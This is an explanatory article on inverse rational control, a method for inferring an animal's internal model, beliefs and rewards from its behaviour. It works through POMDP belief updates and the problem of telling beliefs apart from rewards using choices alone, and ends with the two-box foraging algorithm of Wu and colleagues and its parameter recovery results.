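# Inverse rational control: inferring an animal's internal model, beliefs and rewards from its behavior

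## Rational action under a mistaken internal model

Inverse rational control (IRC) is a method in computational neuroscience that uses an animal's behavior to infer how it assumes the world works, what it believes from moment to moment, and what it wants. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow named the method in *Inverse Rational Control* (2018). Animals in experiments often earn less reward than they could. IRC tries to explain this by searching for a set of assumptions, possibly false ones, under which the animal's actions would have been the best available.

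Suppose an animal feeds from a closed box in which food appears at random, and opening the lid takes effort. After a meal, the animal waits a moment, opens the box, finds nothing, then waits and opens it again. This frequent checking is rational if the animal believes that food returns quickly, even though it looks like wasted energy to an observer who knows how slowly the food returns.

An animal's internal model is its set of assumptions about how the world changes and how its observations arise. An agent (an animal, a person or a program that chooses actions) is rational if it does what is best according to its own internal model and rewards, and optimal if it does what is best in the actual task. A rational agent is optimal only when its model is right and it values what the experimenter rewards. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*,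 Pitkow defined rational as "optimal but for the wrong model." Rice University's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* (2020) gives the example of a hunter that hears many noises. If a single prey animal is making all of them, the hunter should keep after one noise. A hunter that mistakenly thinks many animals are nearby will keep scanning its surroundings instead, which is rational given its belief but suboptimal in the actual situation.

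The method assumes rationality in this sense rather than discovering it. Pitkow conceded in the same interview that behavior without a reason counts as irrational by definition, and added that researchers may have failed to find the reason. Someone free to invent assumptions could rationalize almost any behavior, so IRC needs a fixed family of candidate models and a way to score each one against the data.

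### Decisions when the state is hidden

The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard definitions for artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot lost in an office building. The same definitions apply to the foraging animal.

The state $s$ is the part of the world that affects what happens next, which here is whether the box holds food. At each time step the agent takes an action $a$, such as waiting or opening the box, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent also receives a reward $R(s,a)$, which is negative when the action's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away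 by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a meal ten steps away is worth about a third of a meal now. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.

If the agent could always see the state, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process. In a POMDP it receives only an observation $o$, with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. A single observation may not identify the state, so the agent also has to use what it remembers. It can compress that memory into a belief $b(s)$, the probability it assigns to each possible state given its internal model and its past observations and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues considered but rejected keeping only the most probable state, because an agent has to know how unsure it is. A lost robot, for example, should sometimes stop and ask for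 directions. If the agent computes the belief properly from a correct model, the rest of its history adds no information about the present state.

A belief differs from a running tally of successes. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes an experiment with two foraging sites. Only one site is active at any moment, it gives rewards only some of the time, and the active site switches at random. One reward therefore proves that the present site is active, and ten in a row prove no more than one does, while a failure is only partial evidence of a switch. An animal that added up rewards and failures would miss this asymmetry.

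### How a belief changes

After each action and observation, the agent replaces its old belief $b$ with a new one, $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

This update applies Bayes' rule once per time step. The sum in the numerator is the agent's prediction of the current state, based on its old belief and the changes it expects. The factor in front of the sum weights each state by how likely the new observation would be in that state. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

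Take one box with no outward sign of its contents. At each step, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.10, and food already there vanishes with probability 0.05. When the forager opens the box it eats whatever is inside, so immediately afterwards it knows that the box is empty and its belief is 0. While it waits it learns nothing, and only the prediction does any work. Writing $b$ for the probability that the box holds food,

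$$b' = 0.95\,b + 0.10\,(1-b).$$

A second forager has the wrong numbers in mind. It assumes that food appears with probability 0.20 and vanishes with probability 0.10, twice the true rates. The two beliefs climb at different speeds:

| Steps since the box was emptied | Belief under the correct model | Belief under the mistaken model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.257 | 0.438 |
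| 4 | 0.319 | 0.507 |

Suppose each forager opens the box as soon as its belief exceeds 0.30. The mistaken one opens after two steps and the correct one after four. At two steps the true chance of food is 0.185, so the mistaken forager finds food on fewer than one opening in five while expecting it on one in three. If the box were left unopened for long enough, both beliefs would settle at two thirds, because doubling both rates leaves their ratio unchanged. The mistaken forager is therefore right about how often an undisturbed box holds food, and its only error is to overestimate how fast the box changes.

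Observations enter through the other factor. Wu and colleagues gave the boxes in their task a color that hints at the contents. A simplified version could use two colors, with the box showing red 60% of the time when it holds food and 40% of the time when it does not, and blue otherwise. After two steps, a red signal raises the correct forager's belief from 0.185 to 0.254, and a blue signal lowers the mistaken forager's belief from 0.340 to 0.256, so the two are almost equally confident that the box holds food despite seeing opposite evidence.

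### From beliefs to actions

What should an agent do with a belief? The best action depends on what it pays now and on where it leaves the agent afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together by defining $Q(b,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ with belief $b$ and acting as well as possible from then on:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(b',a')$$

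The first term is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the agent thinks possible. The second is the discounted value of the best next action under the updated belief $b'$, averaged over the observations that might follow. Because the equation accounts for changes in belief, it includes the value of information. A forager that opens a box may get a meal, and it also learns what was inside.

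Kaelbling and colleagues noted that the first term seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They explained that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so the reward averaged over the belief equals the true expected reward. IRC does not require the model to be correct. The mistaken forager plans with the reward averaged over its own belief, which differs from the true expected reward.

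The box example shows how much a mistaken model can reduce a forager's reward. Suppose food adds 1 to the reward, opening the box subtracts 0.3 and waiting changes nothing. The threshold of 0.30 is then the belief at which a single opening breaks even. A forager that plans ahead waits longer, because opening the box also resets the wait. If it maximizes its average gain per step, which is roughly what a discount factor very close to 1 amounts to, its best plan under the correct model is to open the box every ninth step, when its belief has reached 0.51. This gains about 0.024 per step. Under the mistaken model, the best plan is to open it every fourth step, again at a belief of 0.51, with an expected gain of about 0.052 per step. In the real box, that plan yields about 0.005 per step, a fifth of what the forager could have gained, even though it planned without error.

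Real animals do not act like clockwork, and a strictly optimal policy makes a poor statistical model of them. It gives the best action probability 1 and every other action probability 0, so one stray choice would rule out the true explanation along with the false ones. It also jumps abruptly when a parameter shifts the balance between two actions, which defeats fitting methods that rely on derivatives. Wu and colleagues therefore used a softmax policy:

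$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{Q(b,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(b,a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how closely choices follow values. When two actions differ in value by 0.2, an agent with $\tau = 0.2$ chooses the better one about 73% of the time, and an agent with $\tau = 0.05$ does so about 98% of the time. The probability of choosing the best action approaches 100% as $\tau$ falls toward zero, and all actions become equally likely as $\tau$ rises without limit.

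Researchers disagree about what the randomness represents. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe two ways to derive the same formula. Economists derive it for someone who always takes the best option but has passing preferences the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers usually derive it for an agent that places some value on randomness itself. Wu and colleagues introduced it as an approximation to the optimal policy and accepted that it makes the agent slightly less than rational. All three interpretations use the same formula, so we cannot tell from a fitted temperature which one is true of an animal.

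### Two sets of parameters and one score

IRC uses separate parameters for the real task and the agent's model of it. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) write $\phi$ for the world parameters, the true settings of the task, which the experimenter chose and knows. The internal parameters $\theta$ are the settings the agent assumes, together with its subjective rewards, which are what outcomes and actions are worth to the agent, including the effort they take. Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly. For the mistaken forager, $\phi$ contains the rates 0.10 and 0.05, while $\theta$ contains the rates 0.20 and 0.10 and the cost 0.3.

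The world parameters determine events, such as when food appears, while the internal parameters determine how the agent updates its belief, what value it attaches to each action, and therefore what it does. Wu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the structure of the task, for instance that food comes and goes at fixed rates, and can be wrong only about the parameter values. They suggest that the approach could also test for mistaken structure, such as a superstition that two independent boxes are linked, if the researcher includes that possibility in the family of models.

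As Pitkow described the search to Cashin-Garbutt, researchers give the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each optimal for a different world. They then find the agent that behaves most like the animal and use its assumptions, preferences and beliefs as their estimate of the animal's.

"Most like" needs a measure, and IRC uses the likelihood, the probability that an agent with internal parameters $\theta$ would have produced the recorded actions. In the simplest case the experimenter sees the same observations as the agent and can compute the belief $b_t$ at every step for any proposed $\theta$. The likelihood of a sequence of $T$ actions is then a product:

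$$L(\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid b_t;\,\theta)$$

The full likelihood of the data also includes the probabilities of changes in the world, but these depend on $\phi$ and not on $\theta$, so they do not affect the comparison between candidates. If the agent's observations are private, as when noise arises in its senses, the experimenter must average over what it might have perceived. The experimenter is then making inferences about an agent that is itself making inferences about the world.

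Suppose a forager considers only the present step ($\gamma = 0$), so that waiting is worth 0 and opening is worth $b - 0.3$, and has a temperature of 0.1. After emptying the box, it waits on the first step and opens the box on the second. With correct beliefs of 0.100 and 0.185 at those steps, these actions have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.24, for a likelihood of 0.21. With mistaken beliefs of 0.200 and 0.340, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.60, for a likelihood of 0.44. One such cycle favors the mistaken model by a factor of about two, and ten identical cycles favor it by a factor of about 1,400. However, this comparison fixes the penalty for opening at 0.3, and a model with correct beliefs and a smaller penalty might fit the behavior just as well.

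### Neighboring methods

Several older methods also infer what drives an agent's decisions from its behavior, and they differ in what they assume is known. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the agent's rewards and usually assumes that its model of the world is known and correct. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists make much the same assumption, called rational expectations, when they set the agent's subjective probabilities equal to the actual ones. Such a method has to explain the forager that opens its box too often entirely by its rewards, perhaps by estimating that the animal barely minds the effort.

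Researchers use the term "inverse optimal control" for different problems. Wu and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues after them, use it when the rewards are known and the researcher estimates the dynamics that the agent assumes. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) use it for estimating costs. Their examples take the dynamics and noise of human movement as given, and they argue that experimenters usually understand the cost function least. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) estimate both a person's perceptual uncertainty and the costs of acting.

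IRC assumes that the agent is rational and that the task's true settings and general structure are known. It jointly estimates the agent's subjective rewards and the dynamics and observation reliability that the agent assumes. It then infers the agent's beliefs at each moment from these estimates and the experimental record.

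## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from rewards

A forager that opens its box too often may overestimate the chance of finding food, or it may barely mind the effort. Its choices alone cannot show which explanation is right unless the observer limits what the animal might believe or want.

Suppose food is worth 1, and an animal opens a box only when the true chance of food, $p$, exceeds 0.5. Perhaps its beliefs are accurate and opening costs it 0.5. It then expects to gain $p - 0.5$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5. But the animal could also be a pessimist that believes the chance is only $0.6p$, and for which opening costs 0.3. Its expected gain is

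$$0.6p - 0.3 = 0.6\,(p - 0.5),$$

which is positive in exactly the same cases. There is nothing special about 0.6. An animal that believes the chance is $kp$, and for which opening costs $k/2$, has the same threshold for any positive $k$ up to 1.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behavior in the situations observed. Randomness in the animal's choices does not help distinguish them, because a softmax policy depends on values divided by the temperature. At $p = 0.7$, the accurate animal expects to gain 0.2 and the pessimist 0.12. If their temperatures are 0.1 and 0.06, both open the box 88% of the time. More trials would locate the threshold more precisely, but the cost is not identifiable, even with unlimited data of this kind.

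### Base rates and payoffs

The same trade-off appears in signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and animals classify ambiguous stimuli. On each trial the observer receives evidence $x$, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is higher for stimulus S2 than for stimulus S1. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity $d'$. The observer reports S2 when $x$ exceeds a criterion $c$, measured from the midpoint between the means.

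Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that produces the most correct answers, which depends on how common each stimulus is. They also point out that a large enough difference in rewards can outweigh the base rates. If correct reports of S1 and S2 earn $R_1$ and $R_2$ and errors earn nothing, the criterion that maximizes expected reward is

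$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{P(\mathrm{S1})\,R_1}{P(\mathrm{S2})\,R_2}.$$

The observer's criterion depends on base rates and rewards only through their product. With $d' = 1$, an observer that thinks S1 is three times as common as S2 and values both correct answers equally sets its criterion at about 1.10. So does an observer that thinks the stimuli are equally common but values a correct S1 report three times as much as a correct S2 report.

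*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows this in practice. Four rats were trained to classify brief chords as low or high. In one condition, low chords made up half the trials and every correct response earned a reward. In another, low chords made up only a quarter of the trials. Correct responses to low chords were still always rewarded, but correct responses to high chords were rewarded only a quarter or half of the time, depending on the chord. Multiplying frequency by reward probability gives the same ratios in both conditions, so the same criterion maximizes reward in both. The rats adopted reward-maximizing criteria throughout, as did pigeons in a similar experiment. Someone who knew only a rat's criterion could not have worked out which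 of these two conditions it had experienced. The rats may not have tracked base rates and payoffs separately either, since the researchers traced the shifts in criterion to accumulated rewards.

Perception could also explain the same choices. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* models a monkey's choices by treating the effect of reward as a shift in the criterion, but notes that an opposite shift in the evidence would have the same result.

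### Wald's complete class theorem

The trade-off extends well beyond two stimuli. Consider an agent with prior belief $b_0(s)$ that sees evidence $x$, which has probability $f(x \mid s)$ in state $s$. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be its loss (negative reward) from action $a$. After applying Bayes' rule, the agent chooses the action that minimizes

$$\sum_s b_0(s)\, f(x \mid s)\, \ell(s,a).$$

We can multiply the losses in each state by any positive weight $w(s)$, divide the prior by the same weight, and rescale the prior to add up to 1. This changes the sum by the same factor for every action, so the agent's choices stay the same. If one pair of prior and losses explains the choices, infinitely many other pairs therefore explain them equally well.

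The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, concerns admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), summarizing the theorem for neuroscientists in *Observing the Observer (I)*, write that every admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of beliefs and losses, and that this pair is never unique.

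This short version leaves out some conditions. Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that the result holds when there are finitely many possible states and all losses are finite. For a given loss function, every admissible rule then minimizes expected loss under some prior. The result can fail when the states form a continuous range. For example, someone might estimate an unknown mean, which could be any real number, by averaging normally distributed measurements. With squared error as the loss, this rule is admissible, but no proper prior makes it optimal, because that would take a prior spread evenly over the whole real line. Wald's results for continuous problems require, among other things, that the set of possible states be compact (for ordinary numerical parameters, closed and bounded) and that losses vary continuously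 with the state.

The theorem also does not apply to inadmissible behavior. In the two-stimulus task, a sharp criterion does better than any rule that adds random choices to it, so a noisy animal's behavior is inadmissible.

Some theorists use the theorem to remove rewards from the explanation. *What is value* replaces cost functions with prior beliefs about how the agent will move from state to state, and obtains the same behavior. On this account, an animal walks toward food because it expects to end up there.

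### What sequences of choices reveal

Plans depend on what an animal expects to happen next, so one might hope that long sequences of choices would reveal its beliefs. Take the easiest case for the observer, in which the animal and the observer both see the state, and there is enough data to know the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of every action in every state. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

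$$\tau \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Under a softmax policy, choice probabilities determine only the differences between action values, measured in units of the temperature. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state would leave these probabilities unchanged. If the agent were strictly optimal, we could infer from its choices only which action is best, not by how much.

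Counting the unknowns shows how far short the data fall. With three states and two actions, the observer learns three numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. The explanation contains six rewards, one for each combination of state and action. Each combination also has three transition probabilities, of which two are free because they add up to 1, which makes 12 in total. The discount factor brings the number of unknowns to 19, even with the temperature set to 1. (Rawat and Rust print a general formula that gives 22. It counts three rewards instead of six, and all 18 transition probabilities although six of them follow from the rest.)

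Suppose the observer already knows the transition probabilities the animal assumes, and the discount factor as well. Many reward functions still fit. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state and define new rewards

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

Potential-based reward shaping changes the reward at each step by adding the discounted potential of the next state and subtracting the potential $h(s)$ of the present one. Over a whole sequence these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. The new action values are $Q(s,a) - h(s)$, so the differences between the values of actions in the same state do not change.

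Consider an animal that moves between a den and a food patch, with a discount factor of 0.9. From the den it can walk to the patch, which costs 0.2. At the patch it can eat, which is worth 1 and takes it back to the den. Staying in either place is worth 0. Give the patch a potential of 1 and the den a potential of 0:

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the den | 0 | 0 |
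| Walk to the patch | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Eat and return to the den | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at the patch | 0 | −0.1 |

With the original rewards, the animal tolerates the walk to get the food, whereas with the shaped rewards it enjoys walking and gets nothing from eating. Its choice probabilities are the same in both cases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the original proof that shaping preserves optimal policies, and identifies all the reward changes that preserve them in a given task.

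An even simpler solution fits any behavior. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of its probability, $R(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. Under this reward, the animal acts as it does because it likes acting that way. In their version of the Bellman equation, the value of a state is $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. If every future state has value 0, then $Q(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, and the value of the present state is the logarithm of the sum of the choice probabilities, which is $\ln 1 = 0$, so the solution is consistent. With the ordinary Bellman equation, the observer also has to subtract the logarithm of the largest choice probability in each state from the reward.

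Since every future state has the same value, the animal's expectations and discounting make no difference to its choices, so any transition probabilities and any discount factor will fit. Economists have known of this problem for decades. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions, and Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities alone cannot separate it from current payoffs unless the analyst restricts preferences. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) starts from the same results and adds a second discount parameter for people who give extra weight to the present, which makes the problem harder because both parameters must be separated from the payoffs.

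### Does simplicity pick out the right explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation that fits an agent's behavior is not enough to infer its rewards. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes any false beliefs, poor foresight and systematic mistakes. Even if an observer knows the agent's policy and environment perfectly, every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces that policy.

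Some of these combinations are absurd but very simple:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy whatever the rewards.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent has the negatives of those rewards, and its planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Any planner-reward pair that reproduces the behavior is enough to compute the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs need only the policy and a few extra instructions, which puts them close to this minimum. Another explanation, about as simple as the true one, reverses the agent's rewards and uses a planner that pursues the opposite of the rewards it is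 given. Under this explanation, a forager hates food and always makes what it considers the worst choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is a conjecture, with qualitative support, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For instance, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

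The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the reasonable pair of planner and reward is more complex than the absurd pairs. The reasonable pair may well be complex, but so is human behavior, and the shortest program that generates the behavior might use the person's real goals and biases to do so. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they would have to contain it. The argument's reasoning would also count against simplicity in physics. One could write the entire history of the universe into its starting conditions and have laws that do nothing, and few physicists would abandon simplicity for that reason. A defender could answer that predicting behavior does not require separating planner from reward, so the shortest program may not contain that division.

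The mirror image is harder to dismiss because it is at most a few symbols longer or shorter than the true explanation, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone is not enough, and that observers also need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. IRC makes one such assumption, that the animal is rational. This rules out the mirror image and the agent that wants nothing, but not the pessimist, which plans as well as the animal with accurate beliefs.

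### Ways to narrow the possibilities

One solution is to assume that the animal's beliefs are correct, which is called rational expectations. An animal that opens its box when $p$ exceeds 0.5 must then have an effort cost of 0.5. If the animal actually underestimates $p$, we will overestimate its effort cost, and its choices won't reveal the error.

Even with correct beliefs, shaping can change the rewards without changing the choices, so economists usually also fix the reward of one action in every state. For the animal with the den, assuming that staying is worth 0 in both places rules out the shaped rewards, under which staying at the patch is worth −0.1. But an animal that fears predators might dislike staying at the patch. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the choices perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

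Identifying the discount factor also requires a restriction. Researchers often look for situations that have the same immediate reward but different future prospects. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that this kind of restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, though not always to one. The restriction also limits which choices the model can explain, so it can be tested against data.

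The opposite solution is to treat the rewards as known and estimate the beliefs. If the effort of opening counts as a reward of −0.3, a threshold of 0.5 implies that the animal believes the probability is $0.6p$. This is convincing only where the researcher has good grounds for the assumed rewards, and an experimenter can control the amount of food but not how much the animal minds the effort.

IRC leaves both beliefs and rewards unknown but restricts them to a family with few parameters. The box without any outward sign of its contents shows how much this can achieve. Suppose a forager assumes that food appears with probability $\alpha$ and vanishes with probability $\delta$ at each step. Its belief $t$ steps after it last emptied the box is

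$$b_t = b_\infty\,(1 - \lambda^t), \qquad b_\infty = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\delta}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \alpha - \delta.$$

If the forager considers only the present step, the log odds of opening the box are $(b_t - c)/\tau$, where $c$ is the cost. By recording how often the forager opens the box after one step, two steps and so on, an observer can measure how quickly these log odds level off. This determines $\lambda$ and therefore the sum of the two assumed rates. The observer can therefore distinguish a forager that assumes the correct rates of 0.10 and 0.05 from one that assumes 0.20 and 0.10, whatever their costs. This works only because each forager in the family has one cost for all steps. If the cost could differ at every step, any assumed rates would fit.

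Choices still do not distinguish the pessimist from a forager with correct beliefs. Multiplying $b_\infty$, $c$ and $\tau$ by 0.6 leaves the odds unchanged at every step. A forager with the correct rates, a cost of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.1 therefore behaves exactly like one that assumes rates of 0.06 and 0.09 and has a cost of 0.18 and a temperature of 0.06. This holds even if the forager plans ahead, because every expected gain shrinks by the same factor. So we can infer from the choices how fast the forager thinks the box changes, but not how often it thinks an undisturbed box holds food.

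Colored signals make the two foragers distinguishable in principle, because Bayes' rule does not scale all beliefs equally. Suppose the box shows red or blue, as in the earlier two-color example, and both foragers know how reliable the colors are. If they see red two steps after emptying the box, the one with correct rates opens it 39% of the time and the pessimist 41%. An observer who relied on this situation alone would need about 2,000 trials before the gap reached two standard errors.

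As another remedy, Daunizeau and colleagues propose placing prior probabilities on the parameters, which helps to produce a single answer. But where different values fit the data equally well, as with the common factor of 0.6, the researcher's prior alone determines the answer. It may be better to report the whole range of such values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for rewards by grouping all the reward functions that a method could not separate even with infinite data.

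Researchers can also add other data, such as brain recordings or choices made in several environments. Using several environments can work because explanations that agree in one may disagree in another. If food becomes worth 2, the accurate animal and the pessimist both open the box when $p$ exceeds 0.25, so this prediction holds whichever explanation is true. But if opening the box costs an extra 0.1, the accurate animal waits until $p$ exceeds 0.60 and the pessimist until it exceeds 0.67. If a reliable display corrects the pessimist's belief, the pessimist's threshold falls to 0.3, while the accurate animal's stays at 0.5.

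An animal with the original rewards and one with the shaped rewards can also behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose a fence blocks the path to the patch, so that any walk ends back at the den, and both animals know this. The animal with the original rewards does best to stay in the den, because walking has a reward of −0.2 and no longer leads to the patch. The animal with the shaped rewards does best to keep walking, because its reward for walking is still 0.7. That reward included the value of reaching the patch, and it stays the same when the patch is out of reach. If the extra reward had depended on arriving at the patch instead of on setting out, the two animals would have continued to behave alike.

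## Inferring beliefs and rewards in a two-box foraging task

In *Inverse POMDP*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed the first algorithm for inverse rational control and applied it to a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. They argued that strong enough constraints on the model make it possible to identify both the animal's rewards and the dynamics it assumes. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extends this approach with a way to look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity.

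### The task

The animal can stand at either box or midway between them. At each time step it does nothing, walks to one of these places, or presses a button to open the nearest box. Food appears and vanishes at random in each box, at fixed rates, as in the earlier single-box examples. In the fuller version of the task, each box also shows a color that gives an ambiguous clue to its contents.

Rewards are measured in units of one piece of food. The model subtracts 0.3 for pressing the button and 0.2 for each step of walking, so crossing from one box to the other, which takes two steps, subtracts 0.4. Resting at the midpoint earns 0.05. Wu and colleagues included this reward, which they compare to grooming, to give the animal a reason to pause.

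Adding a second box means the animal has to decide where to be as well as when to open a box. While it waits at one box, its belief that the other holds food usually keeps rising, until walking there seems worthwhile.

The internal parameters $\theta$ are the appearance and disappearance rates the agent assumes for each box, its costs of walking and pressing, and its reward for resting. There are seven of these, plus the temperature of the agent's softmax policy.

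### From continuous beliefs to bins

A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, and a computer cannot list the best action for infinitely many beliefs, so Wu and colleagues divide the belief about each box into bins. Ten bins per box give 100 combinations of beliefs, or 300 situations with the agent's three possible locations included. They consider these coarse bins realistic as well as convenient, since an animal is unlikely to distinguish 70% confidence from 80%.

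Using bins makes changes of belief slightly random. An agent might assume that food appears with probability 0.20 and vanishes with probability 0.10, so that its belief goes from $b$ to $0.20 + 0.70b$ while it waits. If we know only that $b$ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the new belief lies between 0.48 and 0.55. Starting values below about 0.43 stay in the same bin, and the rest move up to the next one. If all values in the bin are equally likely, the agent stays with probability 0.29 and moves up with probability 0.71. Wu and colleagues approximate these proportions with a normal distribution, which they can widen to make the agent's beliefs more random.

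### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from a guess at $\theta$ and works out how a rational agent with those parameters would act. The value of an action is

$$Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{b'} P(b' \mid b,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid b')\,Q(b',a').$$

Here $b$ is the agent's location and its binned beliefs about both boxes, and $R(b,a)$ is the reward it expects from the current step. This equation averages over the future actions that the agent's softmax policy could choose, including poor ones, whereas in the earlier Bellman equation the agent always took the best one.

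The experimenter cannot see the agent's beliefs, so Wu and colleagues use expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities. EM alternates between two steps.

The expectation step, or E-step, keeps the current guess at $\theta$ and estimates what the agent probably believed at each moment. If beliefs changed without any randomness, $\theta$ and the agent's observations would determine them exactly. The bins leave some uncertainty, which the agent's actions help reduce. For instance, an agent that considers only the present step, with a button cost of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.2, opens a box 38% of the time when its belief is 0.2 and 62% of the time when its belief is 0.4. An experimenter who thought these two beliefs equally likely, and then saw the agent open the box, would raise the probability of the higher belief from 50% to 62%. The algorithm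 makes such inferences for the entire record, using later actions as well as earlier ones, and produces a probability distribution over the agent's beliefs at each moment.

The maximization step, or M-step, keeps that distribution fixed and changes $\theta$ to make the record more likely. No formula gives the best $\theta$ directly, so the algorithm moves along the gradient, the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest. Planning complicates the gradient calculation, because a higher button cost lowers the value of pressing now and of every earlier action that might lead to a press. Wu and colleagues showed that these effects form a set of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly.

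The algorithm then repeats the E-step with the new $\theta$. The likelihood rises each round until it reaches a maximum. This may be only a local maximum, higher than the likelihood at nearby values of $\theta$ but lower than at some distant one, so the final estimate can depend on the starting guess.

### How the data separate beliefs from rewards

In the M-step, the algorithm increases an expected log-likelihood. Leaving out the agent's initial belief and the probabilities of events in the world, it has two parts:

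$$F(\theta) = \sum_t \big\langle \ln P_\theta(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) \big\rangle + \sum_t \big\langle \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid b_t) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the beliefs inferred in the E-step. The first sum measures how well those beliefs follow the expected updates under the agent's model. It depends on the assumed rates but not on the rewards or costs. The second sum measures how well the actions fit the beliefs, and it depends on the rates, rewards and costs.

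The first sum restricts the inferred beliefs but does not measure them separately, because nobody observes them. With this restriction, one set of rates has to produce the beliefs at every step, and one button cost has to turn all of them into actions. Otherwise, the experimenter could explain each press by a high belief at that moment and each wait by a low one, and almost any button cost would fit. As in the single-box example, the way pressing changes with waiting time then helps to separate the rates from the cost.

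The first sum in the formula in *Inverse POMDP* also includes the probability of each new observation, expressed with the agent's parameters instead of the world parameters $\phi$. Taken literally, this would bias the estimate toward a correct model, because a candidate agent that accurately predicted when the boxes held food would score better, even if the real agent predicted this badly.

### What the simulations recovered

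Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm by parameter recovery: they simulated an agent with known parameters and tried to find them again. A version without color cues, which Wu and colleagues also presented at a 2018 conference, ran for 5,000 time steps and gave these results:

| Parameter | Agent's value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance rate, box 1 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Appearance rate, box 2 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
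| Disappearance rate, box 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Disappearance rate, box 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Reward for resting | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Cost of walking | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Cost of pressing | 0.300 | 0.442 |

The algorithm overestimated the cost of walking by 4%, the cost of pressing by 47%, and both appearance rates by more than 20%. The appearance rates the agent assumed were the boxes' true rates, so this run did not test whether the algorithm could recover a mistaken model.

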